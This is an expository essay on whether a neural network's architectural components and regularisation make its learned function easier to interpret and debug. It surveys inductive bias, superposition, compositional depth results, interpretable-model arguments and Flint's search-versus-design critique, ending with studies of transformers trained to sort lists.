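# Whether architectural components make the functions learned by neural networks easier to interpret and debug

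## Architecture, regularisation and the set of functions a network can learn

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. People choose the function's form before training, including how many layers it has, which units feed into which, and what each unit does with the numbers it receives. An architectural component is any part of the design fixed at this stage, such as a convolutional layer, an activation function or a set of separate modules. During training, a computer gradually adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples.

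*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, observes that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Designers have to discover the learned function after training. This function includes both the input-output mapping a trained network computes and the internal steps that produce it. Researchers disagree about how much knowing a network's components helps them discover this function, and about whether it helps them repair a network that goes wrong.

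### From weights to a set of functions

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum z through a simple nonlinear function called the activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise. A layer is a row of units that take the same inputs. With ReLU, it computes h = ReLU(Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W the grid of weights and b the list of constants. The outputs h are the inputs of the next layer. Without the activation function, two layers could be replaced by one, because, ignoring the constants, they would compute W₂(W₁x), which equals (W₂W₁)x.

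Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. For a network that estimates house prices, the loss might be the average squared error. The usual algorithm, gradient descent, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times.

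Now hold the architecture fixed and let the weights take every possible value. Each setting gives one function, and the set of all of them is the network's hypothesis space. Training is a search through that set. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, states the designer's problem: the space must be large enough to contain a solution and small enough that a training set of reasonable size leads to a function that also works on new cases. (Usage varies. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (2024) reserves "hypothesis space" for a wider set that contains all the architectures under comparison, and calls the functions of a single architecture a "model class". The narrower sense is the useful one for asking what a component rules out.)

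Training examples alone don't determine which function a network learns, because infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. Inductive bias is anything in the design or training that makes some functions more likely to be learned than others that fit the data equally well. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) uses the "no free lunch" theorem to argue that every learner needs inductive bias. According to the theorem, any learning algorithm that generalises better on some kinds of data will generalise worse on others.

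### Hard restrictions and soft preferences

An inductive bias can be a hard restriction or a soft preference, and the difference matters when trying to infer something about a trained network from its design. A hard restriction removes a function from the hypothesis space, so no setting of the weights can produce it. A soft preference keeps the function in the space but makes training unlikely to arrive at it.

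Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates this with polynomials. Suppose some data points fall on a straight line. One could allow only curves of the form w₀ + w₁x, in which case the fitted curve is certain to be straight, whatever the data. Or one could allow terms up to x¹⁵ and charge for them, by minimising

misfit to the data + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², with γ greater than 1,

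so that each higher power of x costs more than the one before. Many fifteenth-order curves pass through the points, but the straight line is the cheap one and the fit settles on it. If the data bend, the higher terms can still come in and pay their price. Wilson compared a second-order polynomial, a plain fifteenth-order one and a fifteenth-order one with the rising charge, on three problems and over a range of sample sizes. The last did as well as or better than the other two throughout.

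Wilson concludes that hard restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable, but this conclusion is about accuracy on new data. Someone who wants to understand the trained network may see it differently, because a hard restriction establishes a property of every network with that design before training. A soft preference only gives a reason to expect the property, so someone still has to check the trained weights.

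A network can have a soft preference for some functions even if nobody specified it. When several solutions fit the data, networks tend towards the simplest, which many researchers treat as a basic fact about deep learning. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (2024) argues that the architecture also contributes to this tendency, because it shapes the geometry of the functions the network can form over its inputs. So one component may both rule out some functions and make the network favour some of those that remain, but only the first effect is visible in the design.

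### Convolution as a restriction one can count

Convolution, the standard component for images, is the clearest case of a hard restriction. A greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 pixels. If a fully connected layer maps it to another 32 by 32 grid, each of the 1,024 output positions has its own weight for every pixel, which makes 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights, not counting biases.

Such a layer takes no account of which pixels are neighbours. The *Convolutional Neural Networks* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way before training would give similar results. But in real images nearby pixels are usually related, and convolution builds this into the network in two steps.

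The first step is to connect each output position only to the 3 by 3 patch of pixels around it. With a border of zeros around the image, so that the edge pixels have neighbours too, this takes 9 × 1,024 = 9,216 weights. The second step is to use the same nine weights at every position, which reduces the total to 9. Computing the layer's output then amounts to sliding one small filter across the image. If the filter has −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right, the output is large wherever the picture gets brighter from left to right. According to Ghodsi's university lecture slides, *Deep Learning*, a layer with m inputs and n outputs needs m × n weights when fully connected and k × n when each output has only k connections, before any sharing.

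The fully connected layer can compute everything the convolutional layer can, because the two are identical when more than a million of the fully connected layer's weights are zero and the rest repeat the same nine values. A fully connected layer can also flip an image left to right, by giving each output position a weight of 1 for the mirror-image pixel and 0 for every other pixel. A single 3 by 3 convolution can't do this, because the leftmost output would have to depend on the rightmost pixel, which is outside its 3 by 3 patch. Stacking convolutional layers lets each output depend on more distant pixels, and with two layers it already depends on a 5 by 5 patch. In theory, the stacked layers are still translation equivariant, which means that shifting the input shifts the output with it.

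Convolutional networks are constrained to be translation equivariant, but in practice the constraint holds only approximately because of aliasing, the distortion that arises when a network samples an image too coarsely. Wilson reports a finding by Gruver and colleagues (2023) that vision transformers, image networks without this constraint, can learn from data to be more translation equivariant than convolutional networks are.

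Wilson also describes how to use regularisation to encourage a convolutional structure rather than require it. The layer stays fully connected, but training penalises weights that a convolution would lack and differences between weights that a convolution would share.

### Regularisation

Regularisation is a penalty, constraint or source of noise that people add to training to favour some weight settings over others. In its most common form training minimises

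L(w) + λΩ(w),

where w stands for all the weights, L is the ordinary loss, Ω is the penalty and λ, a number the designer picks, sets how much the penalty counts. With λ at zero nothing changes. As λ grows, training gives up more and more fit to the data for the sake of a small penalty.

Two choices of Ω cover most of what follows:

- squared weights (L2): Ω(w) = Σᵢ wᵢ²
- absolute weights (L1, or "lasso"): Ω(w) = Σᵢ |wᵢ|

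The squared penalty is also called weight decay (*Regularization*, a McGill University course text). It looks similar to the absolute, or L1, penalty, but the two behave differently near zero. Suppose a model has a single weight w and the loss is (w − a)², so the data alone would set w to a. With λ = 1, the squared penalty halves the weight to a/2, so 2 becomes 1 and 0.3 becomes 0.15, and no nonzero weight reaches zero. The L1 penalty instead subtracts 0.5 and stops at zero, so 2 becomes 1.5 and 0.3 becomes exactly 0, which removes the connection. This is how an L1 penalty produces weight sparsity, meaning that most connection weights are exactly zero.

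Dropout adds noise to training by setting the outputs of a random share of the units, often between a tenth and a half, to zero at each step. After training, all the units are active, and their outputs are scaled so that the totals match those during training. Because any unit may be missing at a given step, training tends to spread the computation across many units. This may make the network more robust, but it may also make it harder to identify what each unit does.

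All of these are soft preferences, because for any finite λ the network can still express every function it could express without them. The L1 penalty nonetheless has a reputation for making models understandable, which goes back to linear models with few nonzero weights. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports this claim with caution, since a linear model with very many inputs may be harder for a person to understand than a compact neural network.

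### Modules

A module is a part of a network that does one job and interacts little with the rest. Designers can build modules in, or modules may arise during training. A "mixture of experts", for instance, has many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each input to a few of them. The design determines how information can travel between the experts but not which expert handles what, and two experts may well learn overlapping jobs. Specialisation is the degree to which a module solves one subproblem that no other module solves, and researchers have to measure it in the trained network.

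Engineers also use the word "module" more loosely. Manning's *Convnet architecture patterns*, a summary of a textbook chapter on convolutional networks, recommends organising layers into reusable modules and stacking them in a hierarchy. A module in that sense is a repeated block of the architecture, which may or may not do one identifiable job after training.

### Four things that pass for understanding

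Lipton complained in 2016 that papers called models interpretable without defining the term, and concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas. When asking whether a component makes a network interpretable, it helps to distinguish between knowing the network's design, predicting its behaviour, describing its internal steps, and locating and repairing a fault.

Anyone with the code can know a network's design completely. The design rules out some functions, as with the mirror image, and it also guides investigation. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) notes that researchers know where to look in current networks because people chose the layers and other standard parts, but adds that the effect of one part often depends on the state of others, which can reinforce or suppress it. A thesis, *On Inductive Biases for Machine Learning in Data Constrained Settings* (2023), goes further and counts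 interpretability among the useful features of many inductive biases, because they result from an assumption that a human made. But it is the assumption that is easy to interpret, and a network built on one as clear as "nearby pixels belong together" may still recognise cats in a way nobody can understand.

Predicting a network's behaviour means saying what it will output on inputs it has not yet seen. Testing makes this partly possible without any knowledge of the network's internals, but a test set is finite. Barez and colleagues stress that two models with identical outputs may carry out radically different computations, one relying on features that generalise and the other on shortcuts that don't.

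A description of the internal steps would tell such models apart, but researchers disagree about how good that description has to be. Lipton's strictest standard, "simulatability", requires that a person could work through every calculation in reasonable time, which no large network will ever allow. A weaker one, "decomposability", requires each input, weight and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) prefer a practical test, defining understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict what it will do or to reach some other goal, such as controlling it. This is a sensible aim, but it combines knowledge of the mechanisms, prediction and control, and a researcher can have one without the others.

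To repair a fault in a network, people must first recognise it, and the network's accuracy may not reveal it. Lipton recounts a model, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. In the records, these patients had died less often because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If hospitals had used the model to decide who needed treatment, it would have given patients with asthma lower priority.

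Finding where a network holds some information also does not guarantee that one can correct its output. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave a language model 400 patient cases, 144 of them with a hazard that called for urgent attention. The model flagged only 65 of the 144. Yet when given one hazardous and one harmless case, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity ranked the hazardous one higher about 98 percent of the time. The team then shifted the internal activity in the direction that separated caught hazards from missed ones. The largest shift corrected 19 of the 79 misses but made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong. However, the classifier's success does not show that the model itself uses the information, so the researchers may not have been changing the mechanism that produced the errors. *Does Localization Inform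 Editing?* (2023) provides stronger evidence. It found that a leading method for locating where a language model stores a fact gave no indication of which layer to edit in order to change that fact.

### Why single neurons are poor units of explanation

If each unit of a trained network stood for one recognisable thing, we could describe the learned function in terms of those units, and much of the difficulty would go away. Some units do, but most seem not to. Researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet50, an image classifier. One neuron responded strongly to lipstick and to wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. For the language model GPT-2, the Alignment Forum post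 *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that automatically written short explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or under 2 percent.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "contains a curve" or "is in French". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, two features stored in a single number. Let f₁ be 1 when a text is in French and 0 otherwise, let f₂ be 1 when it mentions a dog and 0 otherwise, and store only h = f₁ − f₂. A later layer can recover the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). The recovery fails only when a French text mentions a dog, because h is then 0 and both features seem absent. If each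 feature occurs independently in one text out of a hundred, this happens in one text out of ten thousand, and the recovered values account for about 99 percent of the variance of each feature. A linear readout can account for at most half of the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

A two-dimensional layer can represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is present, the readings for the other two are negative and ReLU sets them to zero, so the layer recovers the feature exactly. But if all three are present at equal strength, they cancel out and produce the same activations as when none is present.

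Gradient descent finds such arrangements without being told to. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress artificial features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. With five features, two dimensions and features that were usually present, the network kept the two most important features and dropped the others. As the team made the features rarer, the networks stored more of them, in directions that were not perpendicular, often beginning with pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Networks without the final ReLU stored only as many features as they had dimensions, however rare the features were. The activation function is therefore a component with a large and well-understood effect on how a network stores features, and it makes individual neurons harder to interpret.

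Superposition in large networks is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues emphasise, and polysemantic neurons can have other causes. Shi and colleagues give rotation as a simple example. If two features lie along two neurons, one each, rotating the arrangement by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, although the features don't overlap and no information is lost. An activation function that acts on each neuron separately puts some pressure on training to align features with neurons, but doesn't guarantee that they will align. In the words of the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the axes "chosen by the architecture need not match the feature directions chosen by training".

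The same mismatch seems to affect larger parts of a network. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, also respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations are spread across layers. They conclude that networks do not naturally decompose into their architectural components.

### The question and three answers

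Views differ on whether knowing a network's components makes its learned function easier to describe and its faults easier to find and repair. One view is that it does, provided people choose the components with this in mind. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), for example, argues that the more a design keeps functions in identifiable places, the easier its mechanisms are to interpret. Others hold that components explain why training succeeds and what sort of function it favours, but that the particular function a network learns has to be worked out from the trained weights. A third view is that training produces usable structure by itself in networks that nobody designed to be understood, so researchers should focus on finding that structure.

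## The case that components make learned functions understandable

The view that components make a learned function understandable can be put as an argument with four premises.

1. Components exclude functions. Once people have fixed them, no setting of the weights can produce a function outside the hypothesis space.
2. Components divide the task into subproblems. Each part of the network takes a few inputs and works out an intermediate result for other parts to use.
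3. Because people chose this division, they know the purpose of each part before training.
4. When the network makes an error, people can therefore trace it to the part that failed at its job.

If all four hold, someone who knows the components can describe much of what a network has learned and repair the network without searching through every weight.

The claim that components exclude some functions is mathematical, but it holds only for hard restrictions. The claim about subproblems is partly mathematical, because one can prove how much more efficient a network is when its wiring matches the structure of the task. Only empirical evidence can show whether real tasks have such a structure, whether training puts the expected subproblem in each part, and whether people know each part's purpose and can trace errors to that part.

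### Why complex things might come in parts

The idea behind the argument goes back at least to Simon (1962), who described many complex systems in *The Architecture of Complexity* as hierarchies, in which subsystems consist of smaller subsystems down to some elementary level. He offered a reason to expect this in a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who both make watches of 1,000 parts. When the phone rings, Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, then joins ten of those into a larger one, so he loses only a little work when interrupted. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus finishes a watch in about 44 of every million attempts, while Hora finishes nine out of ten subassemblies. Simon estimated that Tempus would need about four thousand times as long per watch, though an exact calculation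 gives about two thousand. On this account, hierarchies are common because other complex systems rarely have time to form.

Gradient descent doesn't build a network this way, because it adjusts all the weights together. The parable gives more reason to expect parts in the things a network learns about than in the network itself.

Simon also explained why such systems are easier to understand. His example is a building with eight cubicles in three rooms. The outer walls insulate perfectly, the walls between rooms insulate fairly well, and the partitions between cubicles insulate poorly. Heat flows between adjoining cubicles in the same room at a rate of 100 per degree of difference, but between rooms at only 1 or 2. After a few hours each room has a nearly uniform temperature, though the rooms still differ, and from then on three thermometers are as informative as eight. Simon called such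 systems nearly decomposable. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others over short periods, and over long periods it depends on them only through aggregates such as a room's average temperature.

The equivalent in a neural network would be a part that researchers could study by itself and whose influence on the rest they could summarise in a few numbers. Simon warned that very few of all conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, although many natural ones are. He also left open whether we understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it looks hierarchic because we don't notice the parts that aren't. Researchers who look for separate parts in a network similarly risk finding only localised computation and missing computation that is spread across the network.

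In an introduction to a reprint of the essay, Cilliers called near decomposability a little optimistic, because the connections that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict. In a network with ReLU units, even a weak connection can change what a unit passes on. If a unit's inputs add up to 0.1, a further input of −0.2 switches it off, and the next layer receives nothing from it.

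### Building knowledge of the task into the wiring

Network designers arrived at a similar idea while trying to improve accuracy on new cases. In experiments on simple images of digits, LeCun (1989) found that the architecture strongly influences how well a network generalises, and concluded that good generalisation requires building some prior knowledge of the problem into the design. The basic rule was to minimise the number of free parameters that training has to determine, as convolution does when it replaces a million weights with nine.

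LeCun's group went on to apply the approach to handwritten digits from the mail. They gave the network the images directly, which avoided an elaborate preprocessing stage that engineers would have had to design. The group chose the pattern of connections and let training determine the features. This was more convenient, but it arguably made the network harder to understand, because engineers who write the feature detectors themselves know what each one measures.

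In *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, Battaglia and colleagues (2018) offered a general way to describe the assumptions in a component: which entities it works on, which of them interact, and by what rule. They call a constraint on these interactions a relational inductive bias, though they acknowledge that this is not a precise, formal definition. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) summarises how the scheme applies to standard components, roughly as follows.

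| Component | Entities | What can interact | Built-in assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layer | Units | Everything with everything | Very little |
| Convolutional layer | Positions on a grid | Neighbours | Nearby positions matter to each other, and the same rule applies everywhere |
| Recurrent layer | Steps in time | Each step with the one before | The same rule applies at every step |
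| Graph network | Nodes chosen by the designer | Nodes joined by an edge | Whatever the chosen graph expresses |

The graph network best supports the idea that people know a part's purpose in advance. If the nodes are planets and the edges join planets that attract each other, what the network computes for an edge concerns the effect of one planet on another. The designer still doesn't know whether the numbers on that edge represent force, distance or some mixture that happens to work. The graph structure is also only one influence on what the network learns. Battaglia and colleagues point out that activation functions, weight decay, dropout, the order of the training examples and the optimisation algorithm constrain it too.

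### How much a matching division saves

The best mathematical support for dividing up a task comes from Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep–but Not Shallow–Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*. They compared shallow networks, which have a single layer of units between input and output, with deep ones. Their main example is a function of eight inputs that consists of smaller functions:

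f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₃( h₂₁( h₁₁(x₁, x₂), h₁₂(x₃, x₄) ), h₂₂( h₁₃(x₅, x₆), h₁₄(x₇, x₈) ) )

The seven small functions form a tree. Four each combine a pair of raw inputs, two combine those results, and h₃ produces the output. A deep network can copy this tree by using a small group of units for each function and connecting the groups only along the branches.

Let n be the number of inputs and let m measure the function's smoothness, meaning how many times one can differentiate it before the derivatives stop being well behaved. To guarantee an output within ε of the right answer for every input, the number of units needed is, up to constant factors,

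- ε^(−n/m) for a shallow network, and
- (n − 1) ε^(−2/m) for a deep network with the same tree structure as the function.

With n = 8, m = 1 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 10⁸ for the shallow network and 7 × 10² = 700 for the deep one. For ten times the accuracy, with ε = 0.01, the figures become 10¹⁶ and 70,000.

A rough count explains the gap. Setting m = 1 limits how fast the function can change, so knowing it to within about 0.1 requires its value at roughly ten points along each input. A function of eight inputs therefore needs a grid of 10⁸ points, while each of the tree's seven two-input functions needs only 100. This exponential growth in the number of points as inputs are added is the "curse of dimensionality" in the paper's title.

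The last step is to bound the errors as they pass up the tree. Suppose the approximations to h₁₁ and h₁₂ are each wrong by at most ε. Because h₂₁ can't change faster than a fixed rate, these errors shift its output by at most a constant times ε. The network's approximation of h₂₁ adds at most another ε, so the total error is still at most a constant times ε, and the constant doesn't depend on ε.

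The figure for shallow networks is a worst case over all functions of eight inputs with the same smoothness. Poggio and colleagues use it because a shallow network cannot exploit the tree structure. Some functions with a tree structure are easy for both shallow and deep networks. Addition is one, because each unit already computes a weighted sum. The product of many inputs, however, shows the advantage of depth. Poggio and colleagues prove the main theorem for smooth activation functions and give a similar result for ReLU.

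In a convolutional network, the exponential saving comes only from the local connections. Weight sharing helps, "but not exponentially", as Poggio and colleagues put it. If the functions within each level of the tree were identical, there would be three distinct functions instead of seven, so the network would have to learn weights for about 300 units instead of 700. That reduction is useful but tiny compared with the drop from a hundred million that local connections provide.

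They also tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained two five-layer convolutional networks, one with separate weights at each position, and two fully connected networks, with two and five layers. Both locally connected networks clearly outperformed the fully connected ones. However, weight sharing may be more valuable to someone reading the weights than the theorem suggests, because it leaves one filter to inspect instead of a thousand.

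### From what a network can represent to what it learns

Poggio and colleagues proved that suitable weights exist, but treated whether training finds them as a separate question. Even if a trained network is as accurate as the theorem allows, some groups of units may not compute the small functions the designer intended for them.

The network also does not have to match the tree exactly, because the bound still holds if the network's graph contains the function's graph. This flexibility helps accuracy, since nobody knows in advance what the tree for recognising a cat looks like. But it weakens the premise that people know what each part is for, because a network with enough connections to contain the right division also contains many others.

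In the position paper *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) proved that every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time is a composition of functions that each depend on only a few variables, and that the number of these functions grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. This seems to establish that real tasks have parts, though those parts may be as small as single logic gates, because the proof translates the computer's program into a circuit of gates. An account of cat recognition in terms of billions of gates would help nobody understand it, so interpretability also requires parts that mean something to a person.

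A task can also be divided in several ways. The product x₁x₂x₃x₄ equals both (x₁x₂)(x₃x₄) and (x₁x₃)(x₂x₄), so networks that group the inputs differently could produce identical outputs from different intermediate results. A designer can force the first grouping by connecting x₁ and x₂ to one group of units and x₃ and x₄ to another. Even then, the first group of units might compute 2x₁x₂ and a later one might halve the result. Danhofer and colleagues list two open questions: which decomposition a network learns when several exist, and whether people can predict or control this.

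Learning the right pieces can also be difficult in principle. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Goldreich and colleagues that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, some functions with small circuits are impossible to learn efficiently from input-output examples alone. This is a worst case, and many useful classes of function are easy to learn. Danhofer and colleagues also show that any efficiently computable function becomes learnable if there is training data for each of the small functions in one of its decompositions.

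A network trained on such data would come close to satisfying the premise about known purposes, because people would have specified what each part should produce. But they would have had to work out the decomposition themselves, which is often what they hoped the network would do. Danhofer and colleagues suggest restricting each layer to a few inputs, which would take less work. They say this can guide training towards the right decomposition and make the result more interpretable, but they offer this as a general observation, not a measured result.

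In a mixture of experts, the designer separates the experts but doesn't specify what each one does. Alex Flint, who writes about AI alignment, objects more generally that components help explain why training works but not what it produces.

### Tracing an error to a part

If each part does have a known job, though, finding an error is quick. When the output of the eight-input tree is wrong, one checks the results of h₂₁ and h₂₂. If both are right, the fault is in h₃. If h₂₁ is wrong, one checks h₁₁ and h₁₂. If either is wrong, the fault is there, and if both are right, it is in h₂₁. This procedure checks at most four of the six intermediate results. The reduction is small here, but in a tree with 1,024 inputs the same procedure checks at most 18 of 1,022.

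The forum post *What program structures enable efficient induction?* (2024) argues that when each component of a program influences only a few others, only a small part of the program could be responsible for any given prediction error. A learner can therefore correct the error by changing only that part. The post is about how a learner might efficiently revise its picture of the world, but the same reasoning would apply to a person debugging a network.

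Some of this reasoning requires knowing only how the components are connected. If no path leads from a component to the output, that component can't have caused the error. If an output depends only on a 5 by 5 patch of an image, someone debugging that output can ignore the rest of the image. In a fully connected network, any unit in any layer could have caused the error.

Narrowing the search further requires knowing what each intermediate result should have been. If h₁₁ computes 2x₁x₂ and a later part halves it, someone who expects x₁x₂ will report a fault where there is none. Some faults also can't be traced to any part of the network. In the pneumonia model that Lipton describes, the link between asthma and low risk came from the hospital records, so each part might have been doing what it was trained to do.

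The forum post proposes that which components influence each other should depend on the situation, as it does for particles in a fluid, where each particle affects whichever others are nearby. This makes a program more flexible but also harder to debug, because the interacting components change with every input, and one has to work out which they were before tracing an error to any of them.

### Whether understandable models cost accuracy

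Even if a designer could choose components that satisfy all four premises, the resulting network might be less accurate than one designed without regard for understanding. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that in areas such as medicine and criminal justice people should use models that are interpretable from the start, and that explaining an opaque model afterwards can perpetuate bad practice.

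The argument that this needn't cost accuracy relies on an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Let L(f) be the loss of a model f and f* the best model of some class. The "Rashomon set" contains every model in that class with

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε,

where ε is a small loss that the user is willing to accept. Rudin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, report a result that if this set is large, then under weak assumptions it contains a simple model. Think of models as points, with similar models close together. If the set is large enough, it contains a whole ball of complicated models. Now suppose that every complicated model has a simple one within a distance of 0.1, and that the ball has a radius of at least 0.1. Then the simple model nearest to the centre lies inside the ball and is almost as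 accurate as the best one.

The conclusion depends on the size of the set, and a task that only a narrow range of functions can solve may have no simple solution. A simple model also isn't necessarily understandable, and Rudin and colleagues themselves say only that it is "perhaps more interpretable". Their support for deep networks comes from examples. They report that some image networks designed to reason by comparison with known cases, or to keep different concepts apart, were as accurate as unconstrained ones. These examples show that such designs can avoid a loss of accuracy, but they don't establish how often they do.

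A later paper, *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), goes further, describing interpretable models as much easier to troubleshoot and recommending them by default for many high-stakes decisions. It also argues that, since researchers can now compute Rashomon sets, there is often no excuse for using an opaque model. This argument is most persuasive for models such as short decision trees, where researchers can search the set. Nobody can list the near-optimal weight settings of a large network.

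The existence of many good models supports this view but also creates a difficulty for it, because a network's accuracy is then weak evidence of which function it has learned. The components have to narrow the choice, and ordinary components may still allow a great many functions.

### What a well-chosen constraint justifies

Kieval (2026) defends a more modest claim in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*. Kieval asks when scientists can treat a neural network as a representation of something in the world and justifiably draw conclusions about the world from it. Philosophers usually require that scientists can interpret the model's elements, as when a term in a climate equation stands for sea temperature. Each term in a linear model has a meaning, even if the model has too many terms for anyone to take in at once, but individual weights in a deep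 network generally don't.

Kieval argues that a design based on theory can partly make up for this. The main example is AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If one amino acid is 5 units from a second, and the second is 4 units from a third, then the first and third can be at most 9 units apart. Kieval describes AlphaFold2's design as imposing this rule, the triangle inequality, on its estimated distances. Strictly, its operations on triples of amino acids make consistent distances easier to learn but don't guarantee them. Because scientists know that the rule holds for real proteins, they have some reason to believe that the network has learned real structure, not just a pattern that happens to predict well in the training data.

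Kieval calls this "indirect characterization". It gives the modeller a justification that further evidence could overturn, and that justification is stronger for a design that fits the problem than for a generic network. But Kieval grants that the network's internal representations remain largely inaccessible even when the design fits. A biologist may have better grounds for trusting AlphaFold2 because of how it treats triangles, and still not know which weights to change when it predicts a protein's structure incorrectly.

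## The case that components explain the training and not the result

Flint objects that components explain why training works but not what it produces. The objection rests on a comparison of two ways to engineer something, which Flint calls design and search in *Search versus design* (2020), an essay on an online forum. Designers build something, such as a bridge or a web application, from materials they understand. In search, people choose a way to score candidates and let an automatic process try many until one scores well. Training a neural network is search, with the loss as the score.

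People design the layers, the loss and the training algorithm, and they can describe each of these well. One of Flint's examples is code that performs gradient descent. A programmer can use it knowing only that it takes a function and a starting point and returns a minimum. But this describes the training code, and it would be just as true if the network had learned a completely different function.

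### How design produces parts that people understand

Flint describes design as a loop between construction and factorisation. In construction, people join existing materials until something works. In factorisation, they rearrange what they have built into pieces, each with a short description. Flint kept notes while writing a small program over about five hours. Most of the work was construction, but at one point Flint moved some code into a separate function. The code repeatedly checked whether a cloud service had finished a job, and gave up after a time limit. After the move, Flint could use it without thinking about how it worked.

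Too little factorisation leads to tangled code that people are afraid to change. According to Flint, dividing a system up before building any of it also fails, because people don't yet understand the problem and so choose the wrong pieces. The same problem seems to apply to fixing a network's modules before training, when nobody knows how best to divide the task.

The essay's definitions build on one another:

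- A *helpful story* is an account of an artifact that is both simple and accurate.
- An *abstraction layer* is an artifact together with a helpful story about it.
- A *comprehensible artifact* is an abstraction layer whose parts are themselves comprehensible artifacts, with only a limited amount of construction joining them.

"Simple" here means easy for a person to understand, which depends on the concepts they already have as well as the length of the description. "Accurate" means that someone who assumes the artifact is as simple as the story will not be harmed or surprised.

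A car meets the third definition because there is a simple story about how to drive it, another about its engine, and others about the engine's parts. A network that tells cats from dogs meets only the second. Its story is that a picture goes in and a label comes out, which is enough for a programmer to use it, but nobody has comparable stories for the pieces inside.

Flint's explanation is that search has no factorisation step. Gradient descent constructs networks by changing the weights and evaluates them by computing the loss, which does not depend on whether people can describe a network's parts. Flint also argues that most valid Python programs are a tangle, so someone stepping through all of them would take a long time to reach a comprehensible one. Well-factored networks are likewise "a tiny manifold within the overall hypothesis space", and even if training started among them, each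 gradient step would probably lead away from them unless something in the training prevented it.

### Rare solutions and the direction of training

Well-factored networks are probably rare, but that doesn't show that training won't find them. The weight settings that recognise cats are also a tiny part of the hypothesis space, and training finds them because the loss rewards accuracy. Flint's argument therefore also needs the premise that nothing in the loss, the data, the architecture or the algorithm favours factored solutions. This is a claim about inductive bias, and only evidence from trained networks can settle it.

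The claim about gradient steps has a similar gap, because a gradient step does not go in a random direction. For example, with two weights and the loss (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², the settings with w₁ = w₂ form a line in the plane, and a random step from that line would almost certainly leave it. But the loss has the same slope in both weights, so a gradient step from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1 leads to (0.4, 0.4), which is still on the line. From (1, 0), the first step leads to (1.2, 0.2). The difference between the weights stays at 1, so training neither approaches the line nor moves away from it. If we add the squared penalty w₁² + w₂² to the loss, each step multiplies the difference by 0.8, and about a tenth of it is left after ten steps.

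The example concerns equal weights, which are not the same as comprehensible parts, so it shows only that training can tend toward a set of solutions even when that set is tiny.

### Networks that sort integers

Flint's main example is a program that must sort lists of integers correctly every time, because a single error would kill people. The task suits machine learning unusually well, since the right answer is always clear and a computer can generate unlimited examples. But even if a trained network passes every test, the tests only cover lists up to some length and integers up to some size. Flint would not trust the network beyond those limits without taking it apart and writing pseudocode for larger and larger pieces until the whole made sense.

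Researchers have since studied how such networks work internally. They used transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer's attention layer lets each position in a sequence collect information from earlier positions. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) examines a transformer with a single attention layer, which sorts in a way that anyone who knows how to sort can follow. To produce the next number, the transformer attends to the smallest number in the unsorted list that is larger than the current one.

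The outcome is less predictable with a second attention layer. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of one small two-layer transformer to sort lists, mostly of 16 different integers. The copies received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They reached perfect accuracy on lists of that length. When the team disabled the second attention layer, some copies still sorted perfectly, while the accuracy of others fell to around zero.

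The networks that didn't need the second layer failed on longer lists and on short lists of consecutive integers, such as the numbers 1 to 16 in shuffled order. The networks that used both layers sorted the consecutive integers correctly and remained almost perfect on longer lists.

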